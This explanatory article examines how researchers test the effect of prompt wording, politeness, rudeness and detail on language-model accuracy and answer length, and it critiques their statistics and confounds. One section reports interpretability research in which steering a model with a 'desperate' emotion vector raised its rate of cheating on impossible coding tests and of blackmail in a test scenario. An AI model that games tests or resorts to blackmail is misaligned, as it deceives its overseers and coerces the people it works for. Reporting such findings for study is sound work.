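Batorski and colleagues also tested which parts of an irrelevant prompt account for its effect on accuracy. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B murder mysteries from a test called MuSR, with a prompt that cast the model as a librarian. They divided this prompt into seven components. The *reframing*, for example, turned the four answer options into four catalog cards, and the *prohibition* told the model not to read the author's name or judge the book. They started with only the instruction on answer format, then added the other components one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the best accuracy.

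Accuracy was close to chance with the format instruction alone. It rose substantially when the researchers added the duty (to file one card), the voice and the role. It then fell when they added the output instruction and the reframing, and rose the most when they added the prohibition last. No single component accounted for the result, and the researchers conclude that the prompt works only as a whole.

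The order in which the researchers added the components suggests a strong interaction. They could have added the prohibition earlier, but their rule led them to add two components that lowered accuracy instead. The prohibition must have done no better than those two at that stage, even though it gave the largest gain once they were in place. This makes sense because a warning about mismatched cards means little before the prompt has mentioned any cards.

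The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that accuracy drops whenever any component is missing. To show that, the researchers would have to remove each component from the full prompt, one at a time, but the sequence they describe does this only for the prohibition. The test was also small. The general-purpose prompts' scores on MuSR are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions. With that many questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

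The winning prompts generally transferred poorly. OLMo scored 90% on arithmetic problems with the prompt the search had chosen for them, but 14% with the prompt it had chosen for medical questions. If the medical prompt asked for the letter of an option, as the published prompts for other multiple-choice tests do, it would spoil many arithmetic answers. A user who copied a successful prompt from someone else's task could see a similar drop in accuracy.

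### Comparing styles over many wordings

A difference between one polite prompt and one curt prompt means little until the experimenter knows how much arbitrary rewordings differ. If the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings is *s*, the difference between two randomly chosen wordings has a standard deviation of *s* × √2. For Gemma-2 with the judge, *s* was 0.5 points, so two templates would typically differ by about 0.7 points and a 4-point advantage for politeness would stand out. With the usual scoring, *s* was 28 points and the typical difference would be about 40, so the same 4 points would mean nothing. (Researchers who study medical questions have developed a formal test for this comparison, described later.)

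The experimenter can write several versions of each style and report all the scores. In this example with invented numbers, the model answers the same large set of questions under each of six polite and six curt wordings.

| Style | Accuracy of each wording (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 71, 73, 74, 74, 75, 77 | 74 | 2 |
| Curt | 70, 72, 73, 73, 74, 76 | 73 | 2 |

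The polite wordings score 1 point higher on average than the curt ones. An experimenter who tried only one wording of each style could have found anything from a 7-point advantage for politeness to a 5-point disadvantage, and 10 of the 36 possible pairs favor the curt wording. If the wordings are a fair sample of each style, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 3.6 points, so politeness could have a modest benefit, no effect or a small harm. An experimenter who wanted a narrower interval would need to test more wordings, because adding questions would hardly change it.

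The best summary depends on what the reader needs. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average over wordings for judging how robust a model is, and the maximum for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product. On a rhyming task, the best wording for Vicuna-13B scored 74% while its average was only 15%. They advise the developer to confirm the chosen wording on new questions, for the same reason that a search for irrelevant prompts needs a held-out test. For an application whose users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

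combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

Vicuna's combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.59), or about 0.30, because most wordings did far worse than the best one.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, report a distribution of this kind for a political questionnaire with 62 statements. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Instead of one standard prompt, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features for each model setup. They then averaged the resulting political positions and divided the variance into parts:

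total variance = variance of the answers to a fixed prompt + variance due to the chosen features + remainder

The first part reflects the model's own uncertainty when the prompt stays the same. The second shows how much each feature of the prompt matters. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all had a significant influence. Most models leaned libertarian and left on average, but a researcher who used only one prompt could have placed the same model elsewhere.

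Debevc and colleagues varied the order of the options so that a model's tendency to pick the first one would not register as a political position. The drawback of averaging over these orders is that a model with that tendency scores near the center of the scale and looks moderate. The smallest models did score near the center, and the researchers warn that this may reflect a weak response to the statements rather than centrist views.

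## Do rude prompts get more accurate answers?

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested five levels of politeness on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model answered 80.8% of their multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, which the researchers had not expected. They have since repeated the test, and other teams have tested the effect of tone on far more questions.

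### The first test and its repeat

Dobariya and Kumar had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, in subjects such as mathematics, science and history. ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, which seems sound because two newer models later agreed with it on at least 97% of the questions.

A phrase in front of the question set the tone. One very polite phrase was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" A rude one was "If you're not completely clueless, answer this", and a very rude one was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral prompts had no added phrase. Every prompt also told the model to reply with only the letter of its choice. GPT-4o answered the whole set ten times in each tone.

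With 50 questions, each one is worth 2 percentage points, so the gap between the very polite and very rude prompts is two questions. Accuracy rose with each step toward rudeness, but the first three increases were each less than half a question. Dobariya and Kumar called the experiments preliminary and listed the small question set as a limitation.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*, that they gave GPT-4o the 50 questions again in February 2026.

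| Tone | Accuracy in the 2025 paper | Accuracy in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The gap between the extremes shrank from 4 points to 0.4, and the neutral prompts fell from the middle to last place. The very polite prompts did worse than the neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.002) but better in 2026 (p = 0.02), and both differences are statistically significant by the usual standard. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, in which case the effect of tone depends on the version. But the p-values are also weaker evidence than they look, because of what the test counted.

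### The unit of analysis

Both p-values come from a test that compares two tones run by run. Each run gives one accuracy score per tone, so ten runs give ten differences. The test compares the average difference with how much the differences vary from run to run, which was very little here. With the very polite phrases in 2025, for instance, GPT-4o got either 40 or 41 questions right in every run. When scores are this steady, even a gap of one question can be highly statistically significant.

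The gap would probably recur in an eleventh run, but as with the boiler letter, more runs of the same questions don't show what would happen with others. Statisticians call whatever a test treats as one independent observation its unit of analysis. Here the unit was a run, while the claim that rudeness improves answers is about questions in general, so the unit should have been a question. (Biologists have the same problem when they measure one animal ten times and count ten animals. They call it pseudoreplication.)

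For example, suppose a rude phrase changes whether the model is right on one question in ten, and is as likely to help as to harm, so it has no effect on average. In a set of 50 questions, about five results will change. If exactly five do, there is a 3-in-8 chance that at least four change in the same direction, which produces an accuracy gap of at least 6 percentage points. If the model answers almost identically on every run, all ten runs will show about the same gap, and the run-by-run test will give a tiny p-value for an effect that doesn't exist outside those 50 questions.

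Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar could not compare the gap between tones with the variation between runs. They used a better test, McNemar's, which compares the two tones question by question. It ignores every question with the same result in both tones and counts how many of the others changed in each direction. If tone had no systematic effect, the changes should split roughly evenly.

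On the 50 original questions, this model scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones. That gap is twice the one GPT-4o showed in 2025, but it is only four questions. Even in the best case for rudeness, where four questions improved and none got worse, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

They then ran the same comparison on 570 questions and got the opposite result. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 70.9% with neutral prompts and 67.0% with very rude ones. The p-value was 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Working back from the p-value gives 38 questions that went from right to wrong and 16 that went from wrong to right. So the very rude phrases changed the result on about one question in ten, as in the invented example, but here most of the changes were for the worse.

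### Seven tones on 570 questions

The larger set had ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions. Dobariya and Kumar also added two extreme tones, sycophantic and threatening. In the sycophantic tone, for example, they told the model that it was never wrong, and in the threatening tone they said they would destroy it if it made a mistake. The table gives average accuracy for five of the seven tones.

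| Model | Sycophantic | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

The original finding did not carry over. Very rude prompts scored only 0.2 points higher than very polite ones on GPT-4o and the same on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored 2.3 points lower on GPT-5-nano and 5.6 points lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

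Some of the other gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points, or about 63 questions, when threatening prompts replaced neutral ones. Dobariya and Kumar tested this difference only run by run, but the averages allow a rough check. Even under the least favorable assumption about how many answers switched between right and wrong, a loss of 63 out of 570 is almost four standard errors from zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 59 questions with the sycophantic phrases, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about three in a billion. These phrases would very probably also lower the same models' scores on similar new questions.

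The evidence that threats *help* Gemini 2.5 Flash is much weaker. The gain of 1.3 points is only seven or eight questions. It was statistically significant when runs were compared, but it would be significant in a test that compared questions only if the model did worse under threats on hardly any of them. The paper also reports a significant effect of tone for this model in 39 of the 57 subjects. Each subject has only ten questions, so two changed answers can move its score by 20 points, and Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that it is hard to generalize from such small sets.

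### Other differences between the phrases

Even if a threatening phrase reliably lowers accuracy, its tone may not be the cause, because the phrases differed in more than tone. The published examples of polite and rude phrases run from 5 to 11 words, while the two sycophantic examples have 24 and 31. Neutral prompts have no added phrase, so every comparison with neutral also compares extra text with none. On the 50 questions in 2026, neutral prompts came last for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as they would if almost any added phrase had helped on that set. A bland phrase such as "Here is the next question" would have been a useful control.

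The phrases also differed in content. Several rude ones expressed doubt about the model's ability, while the sycophantic ones expressed total confidence in it. One phrase classed as rude, "Try to focus and try to answer this question", is barely rude and might work as an instruction to concentrate. Some threats stated a penalty for a wrong answer, which makes accuracy sound more important. The experiment did not include polite requests for care, or insults that mentioned neither ability nor accuracy.

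Refusals could also explain part of GPT-5-nano's fall in accuracy. The software looked for a letter in each reply, so a reply that contained an objection to the threat but no letter would presumably count as wrong. Counting the replies without a letter would show how many refusals there were.

Dobariya and Kumar offer a different explanation: tone affects how much hidden reasoning a model does before it answers. A threat might trigger longer reasoning in one model and safety checks in another. As evidence, they cite Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times, which varied by as much as 40% between tones. They describe the idea as speculative, and it can fit almost any pattern of results if each model can react differently. Measuring the amount of hidden reasoning for each tone would test it more directly.

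The papers also list just two or three example phrases for each tone. If those were the only phrases used, even 5,000 questions would provide only weak evidence about rudeness in general.

### An earlier test in three languages

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that impolite prompts often lead to poor performance. They wrote eight prompts for each of three languages (English, Chinese and Japanese) and had native speakers rank them by politeness. The English test used 5,700 MMLU questions. The table shows the scores for four of the eight politeness levels, along with any instruction in each prompt about giving reasons.

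| Politeness | Wording about reasons | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (highest) | "you don't need to provide any reasons" | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 4 | "Do not give reasons" | 79.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | "You cannot give any reasons" | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| 1 (lowest) | "you know what will happen if I see any reasons" | 76.5 | 28.4 |

The ruder the prompt, the more strictly it forbids the model to give reasons. The politest prompt lets the model explain itself, and models often do better when they can reason in writing before they answer. Yin and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in the reply, so a model that discussed several options might get credit for one it did not choose. Both features could raise the scores of polite prompts, regardless of any effect of politeness itself.

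GPT-4's scores don't follow the politeness ranking. Its scores on the most polite and rudest prompts are less than a point apart, while levels 3 and 4, which are adjacent, differ by 5 points. With 5,700 questions, the 5-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, so the wording did affect the scores.

Llama-2-70B's drop to 28.4 is the most striking result in the study. In a separate test of social bias, this model often refused to respond to the rudest prompt, and it may have done the same with exam questions. Models learn to refuse mostly in chat training, and the version without chat training supports this explanation, since its score fell only from 54.7 at the politest level to 51.2 at the rudest. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it isn't evidence that the insult made the model worse at working one out.

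The pattern also varied by language. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with the second-rudest prompt. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) also found that the effect of politeness depends on the language and the model. That study used 22,500 prompts and responses and rated qualities such as clarity and depth.

### Larger tests with questions as the unit

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, came closest to a direct check of the Penn State claim. They took a very polite phrase ("Would you be so kind") and a very rude one ("You poor creature") from the Penn State study and prefixed them to 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, running each question ten times, then averaged the runs and compared the tones question by question.

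Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, higher in 5 and the same in 4. The comparisons are not independent, though, because each very rude score appears in two of them.

Across all three pairs of tones, 4 of the 54 comparisons by subject were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. None of the significant differences favored the rude phrase. The clearest sign of an effect came from the three humanities subjects combined, where Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1). Some of the published intervals are not centered on their estimates, so the tables probably contain a few misprints. For these models and this one insult, rudeness most likely lowers scores by about a point or has no effect.

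*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the Wharton group's first report, helps explain how a small test could find a large effect. The researchers compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and repeated every question 100 times. On some individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points between the two phrases. Some differences favored "please" and others "I order", and they balanced out over the full set.

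The tips and threats in the group's later report had much the same effects. With effects like these, a test of only 50 questions can easily produce a gap by chance, as in the invented example.

### Tone without insults

More recent experiments have tried to change only a prompt's emotional tone. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put one emotional sentence before each question, with the rule that it could not alter the facts, numbers or difficulty. The sentences covered six emotions, including anger, and could be mildly rude. Across six sets of questions and three models, accuracy usually changed very little. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings might plausibly bear on the answer. Sentences written by people and by a model produced broadly similar results.

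Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, studied models that take speech as input. They used a 2×2 design that crossed neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice, for 353 tasks. A language model rewrote each task to sound impatient, with instructions not to add insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. After a check, the researchers discarded 47 of the 400 original rewrites because they had lost information, such as one of the answer options. Without this check, the effect of lost information could easily have been mistaken for an effect of frustration.

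The frustrated wording in a neutral voice changed accuracy by −3.9 to +2.6 points across eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a separate check, the models often labeled the frustrated wording as frustrated, so the small effect doesn't mean they failed to detect it. Luo and colleagues excluded insults and threats, which isolated frustration better than the Penn State tests did, but they did not test the phrases that had produced the largest drops in those tests.

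A study of output length, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), also found almost no difference in GPT-4o's accuracy between sycophantic prompts (88.6%) and very polite ones (88.5%).

### Emotion inside the model

The large drops on GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would be easier to attribute to tone if there were a known way for emotional language to affect a model's work. Research at Anthropic suggests one possible mechanism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave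 them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the space of possible activations.

Researchers can measure how strongly such a vector is present at any point in a conversation. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it while the model works. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model during seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated on the tests about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In a scenario where an earlier version of the model had an opportunity for blackmail, adding a moderate amount of the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

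This is strong evidence that something in these vectors affects behavior. Only the internal state changed, and the prompt stayed the same, so differences between polite and rude phrases can't explain the result. But steering can still change more than one thing at once. The researchers found that the vectors also picked up features of the text unrelated to emotion. They removed part of this contamination and think that some probably remains.

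Two gaps remain between the steering results and a claim about polite wording. First, a rude message may change these internal states much less than steering does. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion vectors at the end of a user's message and again just before the reply, for eight messages that included a complaint about a useless answer. The two sets of readings were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), and the "loving" reading rose before the reply in all eight cases. So an angry message does not simply make the model's state angry. In one of the coding tasks, the "desperate" reading climbed as the tests kept failing, though no user was rude. If the same thing happens in ordinary chats, repeated failure could separately affect the model's behavior and the user's temper.

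The second gap is that Sofroniew and colleagues measured choices about how to act, such as cheating on impossible tests and resorting to blackmail, but not whether steering changes how many exam questions the model gets right. A blogger who read the research tested tone directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?* All 500 answers to prompts in seven tones, from friendly to hostile, were correct. But with only five tasks and no errors, the test could not have detected an improvement and might have missed a modest loss.

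One experiment could close both gaps. Researchers would give a model the same hard questions with neutral and threatening phrases, and measure the activations of the emotion vectors just before each answer. If the threats changed these activations and lowered accuracy, they could steer the activations back to their neutral levels while leaving the threat in the prompt. If accuracy recovered, the emotion vectors would probably account for the effect. Otherwise, the length of the phrase, the penalty it mentioned or a refusal to answer would be more likely causes.

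## Do rude prompts get shorter answers?

The Penn State researchers behind the rudeness tests also measured how tone affects answer length, which matters because companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Kumar and Dobariya reported in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (July 2026) that output length varied by up to 44.3% with the tone of the prompt, far more than accuracy did. In a November 2026 Fortune article, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Kumar as saying that "[r]ude, threatening language expressing urgency elicits shorter responses", while polite and sycophantic prompts get longer ones.

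That sentence credits rudeness and urgency together, and the experiment also combined them. Kumar and Dobariya gave four models the same 570 MMLU questions in seven tones and ran everything ten times. Each tone had a single prefix, which they placed before every question. The table shows any instruction in each prefix about how to answer, along with the average number of output tokens. (For GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's count includes hidden reasoning that the user pays for but does not see.)

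| Tone | Instruction in the prefix | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | None | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | None | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | Evaluate the question "carefully" | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | "Provide the single letter" | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | Do not "give any extra text"; answer "immediately" | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
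| Very rude | No "useless commentary"; answer "right now" | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | Answer "instantly" | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |
| *Accuracy, lowest to highest* | | 87.8–89.0% | 86.2–87.0% | 87.7–90.1% | 85.3–88.3% |

### Where the 44.3% comes from

The largest difference is the 973-token gap between polite and neutral prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, divided by the longer of the two averages, so it doesn't involve rude prompts. On that model, rude prompts got answers 35% longer than neutral ones. But rude prompts got answers 13 to 22% shorter than very polite ones on all four models. Threatening prompts fit Kumar's summary less well, because they got the longest answers on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

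A few very long answers may also have distorted the averages for the Gemini models. With the very rude prefix, five of the ten runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 726 and 756 tokens per answer, and the other five between 842 and 873. The gap of about 118 tokens, multiplied by 570 questions, is roughly 67,000 tokens, which is close to the longest single answer the model can produce. In the higher five runs, one more answer probably ran on until it hit that limit. Most of the other prefixes show similar jumps.

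Flash Lite gave the same results on every run, so its averages can't reveal such jumps. But its gap of 973 tokens totals about 555,000 over the whole set, and eight or nine answers that ran to the limit would be enough to produce that. If so, the 44.3% came from fewer than 2% of the questions. Median lengths would show whether the typical answer changed too. The GPT-4o result looks more reliable, since its rude runs averaged between 218 and 235 tokens and its neutral runs between 268 and 278.

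### Instructions inside the prefixes

None of the three friendly prefixes asks for a short or fast answer, and one asks for care. All three hostile prefixes demand speed, and two also forbid extra text. A difference in length between the two groups could therefore come from either the hostility or the pressure to be quick or brief, and the experiment has no prompts that separate them.

Two comparisons suggest that requests for brevity, rather than rudeness, shorten answers. The neutral prefix is not hostile but includes a request for a single letter, and on three of the four models its answers were about as short as those to the hostile prefixes or shorter. The very rude prefix includes the question of whether the model is "completely stupid", yet on all four models its answers were 7 to 17% longer than those to the rude prefix, which is impatient but not insulting. The rude prefix may have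 produced shorter answers because it opens with its ban on extra text. But each comparison involves only one or two sentences, which also differ in other ways.

Kumar and Dobariya made all the prefixes a little over 20 words long, so that differences in the amount of added text would not affect the length of the answer. This improves on their earlier tests, where neutral prompts had no prefix. But prefixes of equal length can still ask for different things. An order to leave out the explanation, which asks for a shorter answer, can take about as many words as "I hope your day is going well."

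They also scored each prefix with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, mostly by looking up its words in a list. The scores ran from 0.95 for the sycophantic prefix to −0.77 for the threatening one. This confirms that the prefixes differed in sentiment, but not that they were alike in everything else. For example, VADER doesn't detect whether a prefix asks for a short answer. It also misses some of the difference in tone, since the rude and very rude prefixes got nearly the same score (−0.09 and −0.10). Kumar and Dobariya describe VADER as a lightweight check that does not fully validate their measure of politeness.

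The developer instructions told every model to reason step by step and then state its final choice. A model with the rude prefix was therefore told both to explain its reasoning and to add no extra text. The models mostly seem to have followed the developer instructions, since GPT-4o wrote 270 tokens on average even when the neutral prefix asked for a single letter. The token counts therefore partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions. Without the request for reasoning, some prefixes might have cut the answers to a few tokens, and the differences between tones could have been much larger.

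### Tests that separate tone from brevity

In *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (October 2026), the engineer Jim Bennett compared how polite, neutral and hostile prompts affected six models' accuracy, token use and manner of response. Much of the apparent reduction in token use from rude prompts disappeared once he separated their tone from instructions to keep answers short. This is what one would expect if the brevity instructions in the Penn State prefixes caused most of the shortening, although tone may also have had some effect. The comparison was published on the blog of Arize, a company that sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems, so it deserves less weight than a full research paper.

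*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier study, found the opposite of Kumar's pattern. It estimated that polite prompts got answers about 14 tokens shorter than other prompts, after allowing for prompt length. An OpenAI model judged which prompts were polite. Politeness also went with shorter answers when the researchers measured it with LIWC, a program that scores text by counting words in set categories. Allowing for prompt length does not remove differences in what the prompts asked for, so this estimate may not isolate the effect of politeness either. If the instructions that happen to accompany a tone matter more than the tone itself, that would help explain why the two studies conflict.

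A 2×2 design would answer the question directly. The experimenter would vary both the tone and whether the prompt includes a brevity instruction, using the same instruction in both tones and replacing it with a filler sentence of similar length in the other prompts.

| | Filler sentence | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Could you kindly help with this? It is one of several questions." | "Could you kindly help with this? Explain in two sentences at most." |
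| Rude | "Are you too stupid for this? It is one of several questions." | "Are you too stupid for this? Explain in two sentences at most." |

The July study's comparison of friendly and hostile prefixes resembles the tenant's comparison of her two letters, because both compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. The design would also detect an interaction, such as models keeping to the two-sentence limit more strictly after an insult.

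Each cell again needs several wordings. Pairing each of five polite and five rude openings with each of three fillers and three brevity instructions would make 60 combinations. Running each combination once on 570 questions would give 34,200 answers per model, fewer than the 39,900 that Kumar and Dobariya collected by running seven prefixes ten times. Demands for speed, such as "answer instantly", could be a third factor. The experimenter should also drop the developer's request for step-by-step reasoning, or test the prompts both with and without it.

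### How answer length can affect accuracy

Tone, or an instruction that comes with it, may also change accuracy by changing the length of the answer, since a model that writes less may reason less and make more mistakes. Kumar and Dobariya looked for this effect on Flash Lite, where the neutral prefix scored 3 points higher than the rude one, a net difference of 17 questions. The model got 25 questions right only with the neutral prefix, which implies that it got 8 right only with the rude one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.005 for this split, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because this is the widest of the 21 gaps between pairs of tones on that model.

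In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option with the rude prefix, often after taking a shortcut. In one physics question, the model had to choose the angle at which a cannon on a moving truck would fire a ball the farthest. With the rude prefix, it wrote 435 tokens, dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant and gave the textbook answer of 45°. With the neutral prefix, it wrote 10,358 tokens, compared the options numerically and correctly chose 49°.

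A business ethics question in the same group was missing the numbered statements that its options referred to. With the rude prefix, the model pointed this out and said it could not determine the answer. With the neutral prefix, it invented plausible statements and picked the option in the answer key. Only the second reply was marked correct, though a user would probably prefer the first.

The examples make it plausible that some prompts lower accuracy by cutting reasoning short. But they all come from questions answered incorrectly with the rude prefix, so they can't show how often short answers cause errors. They also seem to conflict with Flash Lite's results, where answers were longer on average with the rude prefix than with the neutral one. A few very long answers could have raised that average even if the typical answer was shorter with the rude prefix.

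Statisticians call an intermediate step like this a mediator. Unlike a confounder, it is part of how the cause produces its effect, so whether to hold it fixed depends on the question. A user deciding how to write her prompts wants to know how a phrase changes accuracy overall, including by shortening the reasoning. If she held length fixed, she would remove part of the effect she cares about. A researcher who suspects that hostile language disrupts the reasoning itself wants to know how tone affects accuracy when length stays the same.

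Comparing answers of equal length won't reliably show whether rudeness affects accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that polite prompts get 200-token answers to easy questions and 400-token answers to hard ones, and that rude prompts halve both lengths. Suppose also that the model gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, regardless of tone or length. Among the 200-token answers, all the polite prompts then have easy questions and all the rude ones have hard questions, so rudeness appears to lower accuracy by 30 points even though it has no effect.

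Controlling the length is safer, for instance by having the model reply with only a letter whatever the tone of the prompt. The result then applies to replies of that length, because tone might not affect single-letter replies but still matter when the model has a page in which to reason. The 2×2 design also lets the experimenter compare the accuracy of polite and rude prompts separately with and without the brevity instruction. Polite and rude prompts may still get answers of somewhat different lengths in either case, so the experimenter should check how closely the models followed the instruction.

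### The missing drop under threats

GPT-5-nano's large loss of accuracy under threats does not appear in the July study, where the model did slightly better with the threatening prefix than with the neutral one. Flash Lite's 10-point drop with sycophantic phrases shrank to 1.4 points. Several things had changed since Dobariya and Kumar published their results in May.

| | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
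| GPT-5-nano, neutral | 82.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, threatening | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| Neutral prompt | No prefix | A prefix asking for a single letter |
| Phrases for each tone | Several | One |
| Threat | Destruction or death, sometimes with insults | Deletion of the model's environment, with a demand for an instant answer |
| Reply format | Only a letter (stated for the 50-question set) | Step-by-step reasoning, then a marked final choice |
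| Temperature | Default | Zero, except for GPT-5-nano |
| Gemini's hidden reasoning | Default | Switched off |

The last two rows can't explain the change for GPT-5-nano, whose temperature stayed at its default. The milder threat might have caused fewer refusals. The request for reasoning might have kept the model working on the problem, and the marked final choice might have made its answers easier for the software to find. Accuracy with neutral prompts also rose for all four models, with the largest rise for Flash Lite, from 70.9% to 88.3%. Something other than the threats must therefore also have mattered.

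A test could give GPT-5-nano the same 570 questions with each of the four combinations of May or July threats and May or July reply formats, and compare each combination with a neutral prompt in the same format. If the drop returned with the May threats in both formats, their wording would be the likely cause. If it returned only when the May threats came with the letter-only format, the effect would depend on both the wording and the format.

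## Which part of a long, detailed prompt helps?

Copilot users interviewed by Seymour and colleagues disagreed about whether long, detailed prompts get better answers than short ones. Comparing one long prompt with one short prompt can't settle this, because the long one usually has more facts, more instructions and perhaps a different answer format. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) separated a long prompt into parts to find out which ones improved the answers.

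### A rich prompt and a minimal one

In their task, a model has to choose a word's meaning in a sentence from the numbered senses in WordNet, a large dictionary database. One test sentence is "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." WordNet has one sense of "study" for the activity of investigating and another for the document that results. Either fits the sentence, but the next sentence mentions "the report", which points to the document.

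The researchers used 4,861 items like this one and two main prompts. The minimal prompt contains only the sentence and, for each sense, a definition and at most one example. The model replies with a bare number. The rich prompt adds the five sentences before the original sentence and the one after it. For each sense, it also adds up to six synonyms, a second example and WordNet's internal code. It includes developer instructions that cast the model as a linguist, has a more structured user message, and requires the answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily.

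The rich prompt scored higher in all 11 comparisons, which covered ten models. The gain ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 to 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. This supports the belief that detail helps, but any of the added parts could be responsible. The researchers therefore ran an ablation on two versions of Google's Gemma 4, adding one part at a time to the minimal prompt and then trying some combinations.

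| Added to the minimal prompt | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding sentences | +0.91 | +0.78 |
| Synonyms | +0.72 | +0.54 |
| WordNet codes | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| More structured user message | −0.44 | −0.27 |
| JSON answer | −1.14 | −0.82 |
| Surrounding sentences and synonyms | +1.54 | +1.18 |
| The same two and a second example | +1.96 | +1.27 |
| Everything (the rich prompt) | about +2.0 | about +1.2 |

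The surrounding sentences helped most. On their own, they produced about 46% of the full difference on the smaller model and 68% on the larger one. Synonyms helped second most and added almost nothing to the cost. The WordNet codes raised the cost of running the larger model by 45%, for a gain of at most 0.31 points.

Some of these effects are too small to trust. In a separate test on the same items, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the order of the senses for five models, and the 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy extended about half a point either way. If the margin were similar here, the effects of the surrounding sentences, the synonyms and the JSON answer would differ from zero, but those of the codes and the more structured message would not. The researchers also caution that other models might benefit from different parts, since they ran the ablation on only two related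 models.

### Length without new information

The synonyms added little text but helped more than the codes, which made the prompt much longer and helped little. This suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length. A more direct test is to add text unrelated to the task.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with questions from MMLU. The model answered 59.1% correctly with no filler. Its score fell to 57.5% when neutral filler text brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and to 36.0% when blank space of the same length was used instead. Blank space had no such effect at 2,048 tokens.

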